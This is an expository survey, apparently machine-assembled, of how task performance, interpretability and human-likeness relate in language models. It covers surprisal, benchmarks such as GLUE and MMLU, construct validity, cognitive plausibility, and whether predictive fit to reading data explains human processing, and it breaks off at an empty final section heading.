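# Task performance, interpretability and human-likeness in language models

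## What task performance, human-likeness and interpretability mean

A language model assigns probabilities to words given their context. Nearly all language models in use today are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections come from training on text, not from a programmer's rules. Chatbots and translation services run on language models. Linguists and psychologists are interested in them because people also anticipate words as they read, so a machine that predicts text well might serve as a working model of a human reader.

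Engineers judge language models mainly by how well they do on tasks, such as answering exam questions, and scores have risen steeply. Researchers in computational linguistics disagree about how these gains relate to human language, and about whether their field still understands the systems it builds. Arguments about this often conflate whether a model can do the task, whether it behaves or computes as people do, and whether anyone can explain how it works. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two.

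### From predicting words to doing tasks

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces the idea of predicting text to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who in 1951 tried out ways of predicting the next letter of an English text from the letters before it. Modern models mostly predict words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where the next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear", but not "refrigerator".

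During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network outputs a probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. The program then checks which token actually came next and slightly adjusts each connection strength in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this step over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text or state rules of grammar, because the text already contains the right answers. Almost all current models use the same network design, the Transformer, which dates from 2017.

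This training produces a base model, which can only continue text. A downstream task is any other use of the model. For some years, researchers usually adapted models to such tasks by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on labelled examples of the task. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made it practical to put a few worked examples in the model's input instead. Most models the public now uses are instruction-tuned, meaning that developers have trained them further to follow instructions. This extra training changes the probabilities a model gives to words, so a base model and its instruction-tuned version can differ as models of a reader.

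### Surprisal and perplexity

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is where it stands. For a word *w* in a context *c*,

surprisal(*w*) = −log₂ *p*(*w* | *c*)

and the unit is the bit. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. A word that was certain to come has a surprisal of zero. The logarithm is convenient because probabilities multiply along a sentence while surprisals add.

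The perplexity of a text is 2 to the power of the mean surprisal of its words. The following example uses the sentence "The dog chased the cat" with invented probabilities.

| Word | Probability given the words before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| dog | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| chased | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| the | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| cat | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The surprisals add up to 15 bits, a mean of 3 bits per word, so the perplexity is 2³ = 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing each word from eight equally likely words. If the last word had been "piano", with a probability of 1/4096, its surprisal would have been 12 bits, raising the mean to 5 bits and the perplexity to 32.

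Training lowers mean surprisal, so perplexity directly measures how well training has worked, provided that the models are compared on the same text, split into the same units. But perplexity doesn't show how surprisal is distributed across words, which matters to psychologists. A second model might give "dog" 2 bits and "cat" 6 and still have a perplexity of 8 on the sentence. Studies of reading therefore compare the surprisal of each word with the time people spend on it.

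### Two benchmarks: GLUE and MMLU

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to rank models. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English tasks, nearly all from existing datasets, into one test of language understanding. In one task the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another whether a line from a film review is favourable. In three others, it compares the meanings of two sentences. The remaining four test inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another or which noun a pronoun refers to. The overall score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores.

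Wang and colleagues also wrote 1,100 diagnostic examples, each labelled with the linguistic phenomena it involves. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but not the reverse. They meant this set for analysing errors and excluded it from the headline score.

The best models passed the human level on GLUE within a year of its release, and on SuperGLUE, its harder successor, about a year after that benchmark's release. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) recounts this history and proposes a replacement. GLUE results are informative about models from roughly 2018 to 2020, but they cannot distinguish between current ones.

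Their replacement, MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected them from practice exams and similar material online. One question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. Another asks whether an encyclopedia salesman can recover damages after an explosive charge injures him on a hermit's driveway. The scoring uses word prediction. The model outputs probabilities for A, B, C and D as the next token, and the most probable letter counts as its answer.

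Guessing on MMLU earns 25%. In 2020 the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, already ahead of the 34.5% scored by people without special training, whom Hendrycks and colleagues recruited online. They estimated 89.8% for experts, using the 95th percentile of test-takers on the various exams where that figure existed and educated guesses where it didn't. No single person is likely to reach that score across all 57 subjects, so "human level" on MMLU means the level of a panel of specialists. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and a model that does very well on it is less like the typical adult in at least that respect.

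MMLU too has become much less useful for ranking the best models. Several score above 90%, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and developers of recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report their MMLU scores. MMLU-Pro is a harder version with ten options per question, but the leading 15 models all scored above 87% and within just over four points of one another in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score yet seen. On the paper's saturation index, 29 of 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

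### Three senses of "human-like"

Neither benchmark was built to show whether a model resembles a person. This resemblance is usually called cognitive plausibility, the degree to which a model could be a true account of how people process language. *Cognitive Plausibility in NLP*, a University of Göttingen project page for a 2024 book by Lisa Beinborn and Nora Hollenstein, describes how disciplines use the term differently. Computer scientists want benchmark scores indistinguishable from people's, neuroscientists care about biological realism, and psychologists care about whether the learning process is believable, given what a person hears and can remember.

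In *Cognitive Plausibility in Natural Language Processing*, Beinborn and Hollenstein divide the concept differently. According to Matusevych's review of the book, their dimensions are the decisions that models and humans make, the representational structures they use, and their procedural strategies.

A model's decisions are similar to people's when it produces the same outputs, including the same wrong ones. People are more likely to call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, regardless of its logic, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models show the same bias. This bias lowers a model's score on a logic benchmark, but it is also evidence that the model resembles people. The paper also describes errors that are less like people's. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters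 in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in text. A person who can count to 30 has no such trouble with 29, and an average accuracy score would hide this difference.

To test whether a model's representations are similar to people's, researchers look at its internal activity. The activity of a network's units while it processes a word is a long list of numbers, and researchers can measure how alike two such lists are. They then check whether words that people treat as similar also have similar lists. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The Potential – and the Pitfalls – of Using Pre-trained Language Models*, give the example of number words. People take longer to say which of two numbers is greater when the two are close together. Language models show the same effect if one assumes that more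 similar internal activity corresponds to a slower comparison. The result depends on that assumption, because the network itself takes no longer to process 8 and 9 than 2 and 9. Shah and Varma call such an assumption a linking hypothesis, and warn that many in current use are far removed from what psychologists measure. Studies that predict recorded brain activity from model activity also test this kind of likeness, and they need a linking hypothesis too.

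Two systems use similar procedures if they take the same steps in the same order. A calculator and a schoolchild both answer 56 to seven times eight, but the child remembers a multiplication table and the calculator does binary arithmetic. People take in a sentence bit by bit, look back now and then, and quickly forget the exact wording. A Transformer uses attention, which computes a weighted mixture of the words in the context, no matter how far back they are, and it runs many of these computations in parallel. Matusevych doubts that this plausibly describes what people do, but researchers can still compare the attention weights with where readers' eyes rest.

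The three kinds of likeness need not improve together. In their closing chapter, *Towards Cognitively More Plausible Models*, Beinborn and Hollenstein (2024) report that they could not identify any one approach that raises plausibility on all three dimensions. They recommend treating plausibility as a matter of degree and comparing models on a clearly defined aspect. They also recommend paying more attention to how performance suffers under degraded conditions than to the best performance under ideal ones, whereas leaderboards mostly rank models by their best performance.

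### Two senses of interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which people can say how a model arrives at its output. The word covers two rather different situations.

Some models are simple enough to read directly. An n-gram model is essentially a table of how often each word followed the one or two words before it in some collection of text. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 1/4 after "chased the", anyone can look up the entry and find that "chased the" occurred 400 times and was followed by "cat" 100 times. These counts explain the prediction exactly, because the model calculates the probability from them. A reader can check any prediction this way, but a table with a hundred million rows is too large to take in as a whole.

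A neural network's knowledge is spread over as many as billions of connection strengths, with no table row for "chased the" that a person could look up, so people who want to understand the network must analyse it after training. They may train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as part of speech from the network's internal activity. Or they may alter that activity and see how the output changes. Ku and colleagues compare these researchers' position with that of cognitive scientists, who have always had to study minds they did not design. Such analysis yields a hypothesis about the network, which may be incomplete or mistaken. Critics who call neural language models black boxes are right in the sense that nobody can read one like a table. How far analysis after training makes up for this is an empirical question, and the answer changes as methods improve.

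According to Matusevych, one aim of Beinborn and Hollenstein's book is to connect human-likeness with interpretability, on the grounds that people find the behaviour of a cognitively plausible model easier to interpret. This may often be true, but neither property guarantees the other. Human readers are human-like by definition, yet scientists only partly understand how they read. An n-gram table can be inspected in full, but few would consider it a model of how people understand sentences.

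### Marr's three levels

Much of this debate borrows a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures it uses to do so. The implementation level concerns how those representations and procedures are physically realised.

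Suppose a reader slows down at "piano" after reading "The dog chased the". One account at the computational level is surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s. It holds that the reader continually revises expectations about the sentence, and that the effort a word demands grows in proportion to its surprisal. An account at the algorithmic level would describe how the reader does this, perhaps by holding several analyses of the sentence in mind at once, or perhaps by committing to one and repairing it when it fails. An account at the level of implementation would describe the neurons involved. Surprisal theory is officially neutral about the lower levels, but *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) points out that Hale took his version to presuppose a reader who pursues all possible analyses in parallel.

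Two of Beinborn and Hollenstein's dimensions, representations and procedures, belong to Marr's algorithmic level, and neither covers biology. A language model could therefore share a problem with human readers and solve it quite differently. Even the shared problem is an assumption, because engineers set the model's goal of predicting the next token, while researchers have to infer the human goal. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) records disagreement over whether language serves mainly to structure thought or to communicate. Some critics go further and argue, as *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) does, that surprisal from a language model does not belong even at the computational level.

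### The question in its exact form

If model A beats model B on tasks, is A the better model of a human reader?

Beating B on tasks ought to mean scoring higher on a benchmark like MMLU, but many of the relevant studies compare models by perplexity or size, which tend to correlate with task scores but aren't the same thing. The phrase "better model of a human reader" also has no definite meaning until someone specifies whether it refers to outputs, representations or procedures.

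Researchers disagree about whether language models that perform better are also more human-like. Some say yes, citing earlier studies in which models with lower perplexity predicted reading times better. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reviews these studies, along with a 2022 study that found the opposite for OpenAI's GPT-2, with larger versions predicting reading times less well. Others say no and have built a research programme on that reversal, as in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025). A third group expects the answer to depend on the task and on the human measure used for comparison. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026), a study of eye movements in five languages, provides some evidence that the choice of human measure matters. Activity in a model's early layers predicted the first moments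 of looking at a word better than surprisal did, while surprisal better predicted the total time readers spent on it.

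## What benchmark-driven research rewards and what it neglects

The complaint that engineers neglect human language processing is older than large language models. Keller (2010) challenged computational linguists to build models that read as people do, in *Cognitively Plausible Models of Human Language Processing*. He listed properties of human reading that psychologists had established by experiment. People cope with almost any sentence, even a garbled one. They fit each word into the sentence as soon as it arrives, and they anticipate what is coming, expecting an "or" after "either", for example. Because their memory is limited, they find related words harder to connect the further apart the words are. None of the four kinds of model he compared had all of these properties.

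Keller criticized engineers for rarely using what psychologists had discovered, and psychologists for testing their models on a few hand-picked sentences. He proposed more benchmarking, with standard collections of experimental results, standard texts with recorded reading times, and competitions in which researchers would score their models on both. Most later critics have also accepted benchmarks in principle and argued about what they should reward.

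### Linzen's critique and his alternative

By 2020, the GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards had become a main measure of progress. In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, Linzen (2020) argued that they did nothing to encourage models that learn and generalise as people do. He named the prevailing method "Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed" evaluation after the two features he objected to.

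A "pretraining-agnostic" leaderboard ranks models without considering how much text they trained on. By Linzen's estimates, Google's BERT trained on 3.3 billion words in 2018, and its T5 on about 130 billion a year later. T5 scored more than 20 points higher than BERT on SuperGLUE, almost matching untrained human annotators, although the two models differed mainly in scale. A person typically encounters fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. A model that learned efficiently from that amount would probably have scored lower than T5, so researchers trying to top the leaderboard had no reason to look for one.

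"Identically distributed" means that the training and test examples come from one dataset, split at random. Accidental patterns in the training examples then recur in the test examples, and a model can score well by relying on them. For instance, the people who wrote the contradictions often just added "not", so a model can treat that word as a sign of contradiction.

Linzen proposed a "Generalization Leaderboard" to supplement or replace the existing ones. It would work roughly as follows.

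1. All models train on the same text, of moderate size. Separate rankings use smaller and smaller portions of it, some below 100 million words. One ranking could use transcripts of adults talking to children.
2. Researchers repeat the exercise in several languages, training and testing each model separately on each, so that a design suited only to English gains no advantage.
3. Models learn what the task is from a separate dataset, with as few examples as possible, and never train on the benchmark itself.
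4. The test items are sentences that experts have written to capture how a person would do the task, and that are hard to solve by tricks that ignore grammar.
5. Results include a breakdown by task and by linguistic phenomenon, because a model with a mediocre average may handle one phenomenon very well.

He also considered the objection that comparing word counts might be unfair because children also learn from seeing and acting. He doubted that any plausible amount of such experience could make up for the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion. But he thought researchers should test this by giving models images and other input and measuring whether they then generalised more like people.

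The critique's second objection applies less directly now that developers usually test a model with instructions or a few examples instead of fine-tuning it on a benchmark's own training set. The first applies more strongly, since training sets have grown to trillions of tokens. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on human-scale amounts of text, follows the first step the critique proposed. The last step has been followed less consistently. BLiMP is a benchmark of minimal pairs, each made up of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in one respect. Its items are grouped by grammatical phenomenon, but *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on what models know about syntax, found that only 11 of 25 papers gave BLiMP results by category.

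### What a leaderboard leaves out

In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) applied the economic concept of a utility function, which expresses how much benefit a consumer gets from a product. They treated a leaderboard as a consumer of models, compared its preferences with those of the people who use the models, and found three mismatches.

- A small gain in accuracy is worth something to a user, but it counts on a leaderboard only if the model moves up in rank.
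- A leaderboard treats predictions as free, whereas users pay for them in computing, energy and waiting time.
- Users benefit if a model is fair and copes with unusual input, neither of which affects its rank.

Suppose a simple model scores 78% on some task and the best model scores 92%. A small, cheap model that scores 85% might suit many users, but a leaderboard gives researchers little reason to build it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted leaderboards to require figures such as model size, speed and energy use, so that users could re-rank the models by their own priorities.

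They conceded that cheaper models appear anyway. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster and keeps 97% of BERT's language understanding. Their list of mismatches omits human-likeness and interpretability, but their argument applies to both, since neither affects a model's rank. The market is also less likely to supply these qualities, because anyone who pays for computing wants a smaller model, while few customers need one that finds the same sentences difficult as people do. Keller had named some possible customers, such as developers of software that simplifies texts or grades essays.

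### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

Linzen's example of the word "not" raises the wider question of whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test score serves as evidence about what the tester wants to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. They started from 46,114 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them down using keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts assess the rest against a common list of questions.

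| What the paper does | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with others like it | 35.2% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested. About 59% of all the benchmarks had either a contested definition of what they were testing or no definition at all. The reviewers' judgements were somewhat uncertain, since agreement was only moderate on 46 papers that two people assessed. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

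A benchmark may be valid even if its paper never argues the point, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far when it takes these findings to show that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading. Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, as an example and judged it generally valid as a test of school maths. They were more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models also do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the originals were in their training data.

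Benchmark scores can also be used to test whether benchmarks measure different abilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 instruction-tuned models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of these, after dropping some that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in much the same order, and a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark should agree less. But the rankings often agreed as strongly across the two abilities as within one. A single number for each model's overall ability also predicted which questions it would get right about as well as separate numbers for reasoning and knowledge did.

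A benchmark's format had a large effect on how it ranked models. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). These used multiple-choice questions, free answers that a program checks against a key, or free answers that another language model grades. A shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. It has items like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?", where the right answer is that one can't tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly, and the accuracy score is the same either way.

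Desai and colleagues did not correct for general ability, and *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) points out that any two benchmarks will correlate because strong models tend to do well on all benchmarks. Even if reasoning and knowledge are distinct abilities that improve together, a higher reasoning score is weak evidence that reasoning in particular has improved, and even weaker evidence that the model reasons as people do.

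### What researchers say they want

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the engineering side of the field, in May and June 2022. The analysis covered 327 people who had published at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), about 5% of those who qualified. Respondents gave their view on each statement and then guessed how many colleagues would agree with it.

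| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| NLP should draw more on fields such as cognitive science | 82% | 53% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

Critics of benchmarks were a large majority, but they underestimated how large. Michael and colleagues suggested that there wasn't more interdisciplinary work, despite so many people wanting it, because few researchers know how to get useful results from it. Respondents also didn't agree that interpretability was the answer, since half thought that most research on building explainable models was on the wrong track.

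The sample overrepresented researchers in the United States, who made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members. It also leaned towards academia, where 73% of respondents worked and where people were keener on interdisciplinary work than in industry. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinions may have shifted since.

### Whether interpretability research influences model building

Older language-processing systems often represented grammar explicitly, as trees that a person could inspect. These systems needed much expert labour and struggled with unfamiliar constructions. In *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet (2024) describes the move to neural networks as greatly improving performance but reducing transparency, because whatever grammar a network has learned is implicit. Researchers responded by developing methods to analyse networks after training. Linzen complained in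 2020 that these studies were increasingly sophisticated and respected but had no influence on how mainstream developers built models.

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested this complaint in *From Insights to Actions*. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers around everything published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability, and read the titles and abstracts of several hundred influential papers. Their category "interpretability and analysis" includes studies of how models behave as well as of their inner workings.

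Interpretability research was influential by several measures. The number of papers in this category rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, and most of their citations came from papers outside it. Among the survey respondents who worked in other areas, 60% said that interpretability research gave them research ideas. Over a third of the papers from other areas that drew heavily on the best-known interpretability work proposed new methods, such as methods for reducing bias.

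But Mosbach and colleagues also examined the 50 most-cited papers from outside interpretability, which mostly present well-known models, datasets and methods. The academic search engine Semantic Scholar labels some citations as highly influential, and 28 of the 50 papers had no such citation to an interpretability paper. Most survey respondents thought that progress from 2019 to 2024 would have been slower, but still possible, without interpretability research. Respondents rated it least important for engineering large language models, where 31% said it was not important at all.

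Linzen's complaint was therefore too sweeping, though it fits the design and training of the biggest models fairly well. The study omits the main machine-learning conferences and blog posts by companies such as Anthropic. This could matter here because much of the work on models' inner mechanisms appears in those venues. That work has also grown since the study. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers in 2025 on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside a network, after 3.7-fold growth. The count shows that interest has risen, but the field could still be falling behind the models it studies.

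### The case for benchmarks

Much of the case for benchmarks comes from their critics. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky credit shared tests with driving progress since the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of competitions from the late 1980s and 1990s. Linzen values a common score because it lets groups divide the work, with some writing good tests, others proposing models, and those with enough computing power training them. Without a common test, each group can report whichever examples suit its own model, as Keller saw in psychology in 2010.

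Language models built for engineering purposes have also proved useful to psychologists. According to Keller, psychologists' own models typically dealt with isolated phenomena and did not scale up to realistic data. Neural language models assign a surprisal to every word of any text, and they have become the best available predictors of much human data, including many records of reading times and brain activity, without being selected for human-likeness. This is strong evidence against the view that task performance and human-likeness are unrelated. It does less to address Linzen's concern that further gains might come from ever more data. Larger versions of GPT-2 predict reading times less well, which suggests that his concern had some basis. There is a separate dispute about whether a model that predicts human data also explains it.

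### What makes a language model good

Nissim (2026), in *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About*, argues that the field is trying to do two incompatible things with the same models. Her main example is Italian. Several "Italian" models were built on Meta's Llama models, which were trained mostly on English; only about 0.11% of Llama 2's training text was Italian. Developers then tuned them on instructions that one language model had generated in English and another had translated, and tested them largely on translated benchmarks. One question in the English MMLU asks what the hallux is, and the correct answer is the big toe. Italian uses "alluce" for both terms, so the translated question asks what the "alluce" is and offers "alluce" as an answer. A model can answer it correctly without knowing any anatomy or much Italian. By contrast, the developers of GePpeTto, a small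 2020 model trained only on Italian, had native speakers judge how natural its sentences sounded.

Nissim suggests that the field consider splitting its work in two. Applied models would be tools that developers could edit and correct as heavily as they liked, even if the resulting language sounded artificial. Research models would learn from natural text with as little filtering as possible. They might be small and commercially unattractive, but more useful for studying language. She cites work suggesting that models trained further for safety and helpfulness capture human behaviour in interactive settings less well than base models do, which is one reason to keep the two apart. *The Benchmark Trap* draws a similar distinction for tests. An engineer may measure mathematical ability to find out how accurate a product will be, while a cognitive scientist may measure it to compare the model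 with people.

Under this proposal, one kind of model would be judged by how useful it is and the other by how faithful it is to human language, so a single leaderboard could not rank both. Nissim says she is not fully convinced by her own suggestion and offers it as a starting point for discussion. One difficulty is that findings about small research models may not carry over to the much larger ones the public uses, so researchers would still have to study the large models.

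## Arguments about whether a black box that predicts well explains anything

Nissim wants research models that are faithful to human language. If one of them perfectly predicted how long readers spend on each word and how they would finish any sentence, psychologists would have an excellent forecasting tool, but they might still not know how people read. Whether such predictions would also explain anything is partly a question of logic.

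### From the same output to the same mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examined how researchers argue from neural networks to minds and brains. They found a common argument of roughly this form:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
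3. Therefore, this model does what humans do.

"Does what humans do" here means working by the same mechanism. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false, and researchers don't consistently treat it as true. If they did, they would have to deny that a network correlates with human data whenever someone proved that it works differently from people. Networks that recognise images can mistake a panda for a gibbon after a change to the picture that no person would notice. Researchers usually respond that such a network needs better training or a better design, and they continue to cite the correlations.

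Guest and Martin think the sensible premise is that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data, rather than the reverse. Under this premise, a poor match counts against a model, but a good match doesn't prove that the model uses the same mechanism as humans. Drawing that conclusion from a good match would be affirming the consequent, like concluding that it rained because the street is wet.

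It is a mistake to infer that a language model works the way people do because it predicts their behaviour well. Very different mechanisms can perform the same function, a principle called multiple realizability. Guest and Martin give the example of two mantelpiece clocks with identical faces, one clockwork and one digital. You can tell the time from either, but you would learn nothing about the clockwork one's gears by opening the digital one. Likewise, a language model could assign low probability to the same words that surprise a reader, but for quite different reasons.

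Few scientists would defend the first premise. Much of the complaint is about wording, such as saying that a network "explains" brain data when it only predicts them. Guest and Martin object less to the weaker claim that a close match suggests a network may work the way people do.

### The weaker inference that survives

A match can be evidence without being proof. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives its strength:

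odds after the match = odds before the match × *p*(match | same mechanism) / *p*(match | different mechanism)

Suppose the odds that a model works as people do are 1 to 9 before a test, and that a model with the human mechanism would pass with probability 0.9. If a model with a different mechanism would pass with probability 0.6, a pass multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the probability of a shared mechanism from 10% to about 14%. If a model with a different mechanism would pass with probability 0.05, a pass multiplies the odds by 18 and raises the probability to 67%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a pass is clearly stronger evidence of a shared mechanism when a model that works differently is less likely to pass. Guest and Martin warn that probabilistic arguments also need true premises, so someone has to justify the probability that a model with a different mechanism would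 pass.

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue that a problem with many competing demands has few solutions, so systems that solve it should come to resemble one another. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, apply this "Contravariance Principle" to language. Sorting a list of numbers is easy, and many algorithms can do it. Recognising objects is hard, because a visual system must be fast and reliable and cope with changing light. Networks that engineers trained to recognise objects developed edge detectors like those in the visual cortex, and their later layers resembled later stages of visual processing in primates. Since using language is also hard, Futrell and Mahowald expect language models and brains to have something in common, though they grant that the evidence is less clear than for vision.

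Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, doubts that the principle carries over to language. He argues that language is hard partly because it breaks down into very distinct subproblems, which makes it unlike object recognition. He imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Sharks and dolphins are also counterexamples, since both find prey, but sharks do it by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation.

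Futrell and Mahowald answer that people seem to process grammar and meaning together, and that dolphins who were scientists would learn a great deal from a shark they could dissect. The second answer is a partial concession. The dolphins would learn how an animal can catch prey, and might question some of their assumptions about how they do it themselves, but they would still have to study dolphins to find out how dolphins catch prey.

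For language, current tests may not be hard enough to distinguish between models that work differently. Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, note that internal activity in several designs, including Transformers and older recurrent networks, correlates with brain activity, and that researchers disagree about which design correlates best. They put more weight on interventions than on correlations. If disturbing parts of a network had effects comparable to disturbing parts of a brain, that would suggest a shared algorithm. Two systems with different mechanisms might well give the same answers when intact, but they would be less likely to go wrong in the same way.

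### Whether any model that fits will do

Surprisal theory might seem to avoid the problem because it is officially neutral about mechanism. Futrell, Gibson and Levy (2020) counted its being "representation-agnostic" as an advantage. On their account, surprisal measures how much work a reader must do to update beliefs about a sentence, whatever form those beliefs take.

Suppose a reader is considering four analyses of a whole sentence, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and only the last two contain the word that comes next. That word had a probability of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so its surprisal is 2 bits. Once the reader has seen it, the two remaining analyses each have a probability of 1/2, four times what they had before. Relative entropy, the usual measure of how far a set of probabilities has moved, is the average logarithm of this ratio, which here is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The two figures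 are equal whether the analyses are grammatical trees, meanings or lists of numbers.

In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues accept that the formula doesn't mention representations, but deny that this makes language models interchangeable. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computational-level theory is informative only if it lets researchers identify properties of a system that hold whatever algorithm the system uses.
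2. Surprisal from a language model comes from one particular algorithm, and the representations it uses differ from model to model.
3. Researchers often choose the model that best fits their data, without saying which representations or algorithm they think readers use.
4. So a good fit tells them little about what readers compute or how.

To support the second premise, they compared three small models' predictions with cloze probabilities. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who give it when asked to continue a sentence. The data covered 3,085 sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", which people completed with words like "hive" and "swarm". GPT-2 and Pythia-160M predict the next word, whereas RoBERTa learned to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. All three process text in layers, and a technique called the logit lens converts the activity at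 any layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last.

Each model agreed best with people at its final layer. Pythia had the highest correlation with people, 0.452, and its final probabilities correlated with GPT-2's at 0.92. But the models reached these probabilities differently. In Pythia, the words people gave became gradually more probable from layer to layer, while GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed sharply between the last two layers. All the models matched people less well on words that few people had given.

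In a second experiment, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues used 2,398 sentence openings from the Provo Corpus, a collection of texts with eye-tracking and cloze data, and checked how many of the top ten predictions at each layer were real words. Pythia's early predictions were mostly strings of brackets and other symbols, and its share of words levelled off only around layer 10 of 13. RoBERTa's predictions began as words, changed to rare character sequences and punctuation in the middle layers, and then became words again. GPT-2's share of words stayed fairly high, apart from a drop just before the output.

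These results show that models can reach similar answers in different ways, but it is less clear that the differences matter to psychology. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use one table of numbers both to turn words into internal activity and to turn that activity back into words, while Pythia uses two. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think this explains the gibberish from Pythia's early layers. If so, some of the contrast may reflect how well the logit lens can read early layers rather than how the models represent a sentence. A defender of surprisal theory could also point to the correlation of 0.92. If two models work differently but produce nearly the same probabilities, a researcher who needs only the probabilities can use either.

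That defence is weaker when the choice of model changes the results. RoBERTa correlated less well with people than the other two models did, but the fit alone can't show whether this is because next-word prediction is closer to what people do, since the models also differ in training data and design. Language models usually predict pieces of words, and some researchers have proposed switching to whole words or characters because the fit improves, though each option implies a different view of what readers predict.

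A further argument comes from an error in a dataset. In May 2025 the maintainers of the Natural Stories Corpus, which more than 120 papers cite, announced that its self-paced reading times were misaligned with the text by one word. They recommended rerunning past analyses. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think researchers should also ask why surprisal, if it measures effort on the current word, predicted the misaligned data so well. Part of the answer may be that readers often slow down just after a surprising word, an effect many analyses allow for.

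They advise researchers to say which models they consider cognitively plausible, and why, before relying on them. They also advise reviewers to stop automatically asking for surprisal from the latest model. Nair and Phillips (2026) take a similar view in *Across the Levels of Analysis*. They value language models as a source of probabilities, but regard estimating a word's difficulty as a different project from working out the mental computation at each step of a sentence.

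### Whether language models refute Chomsky

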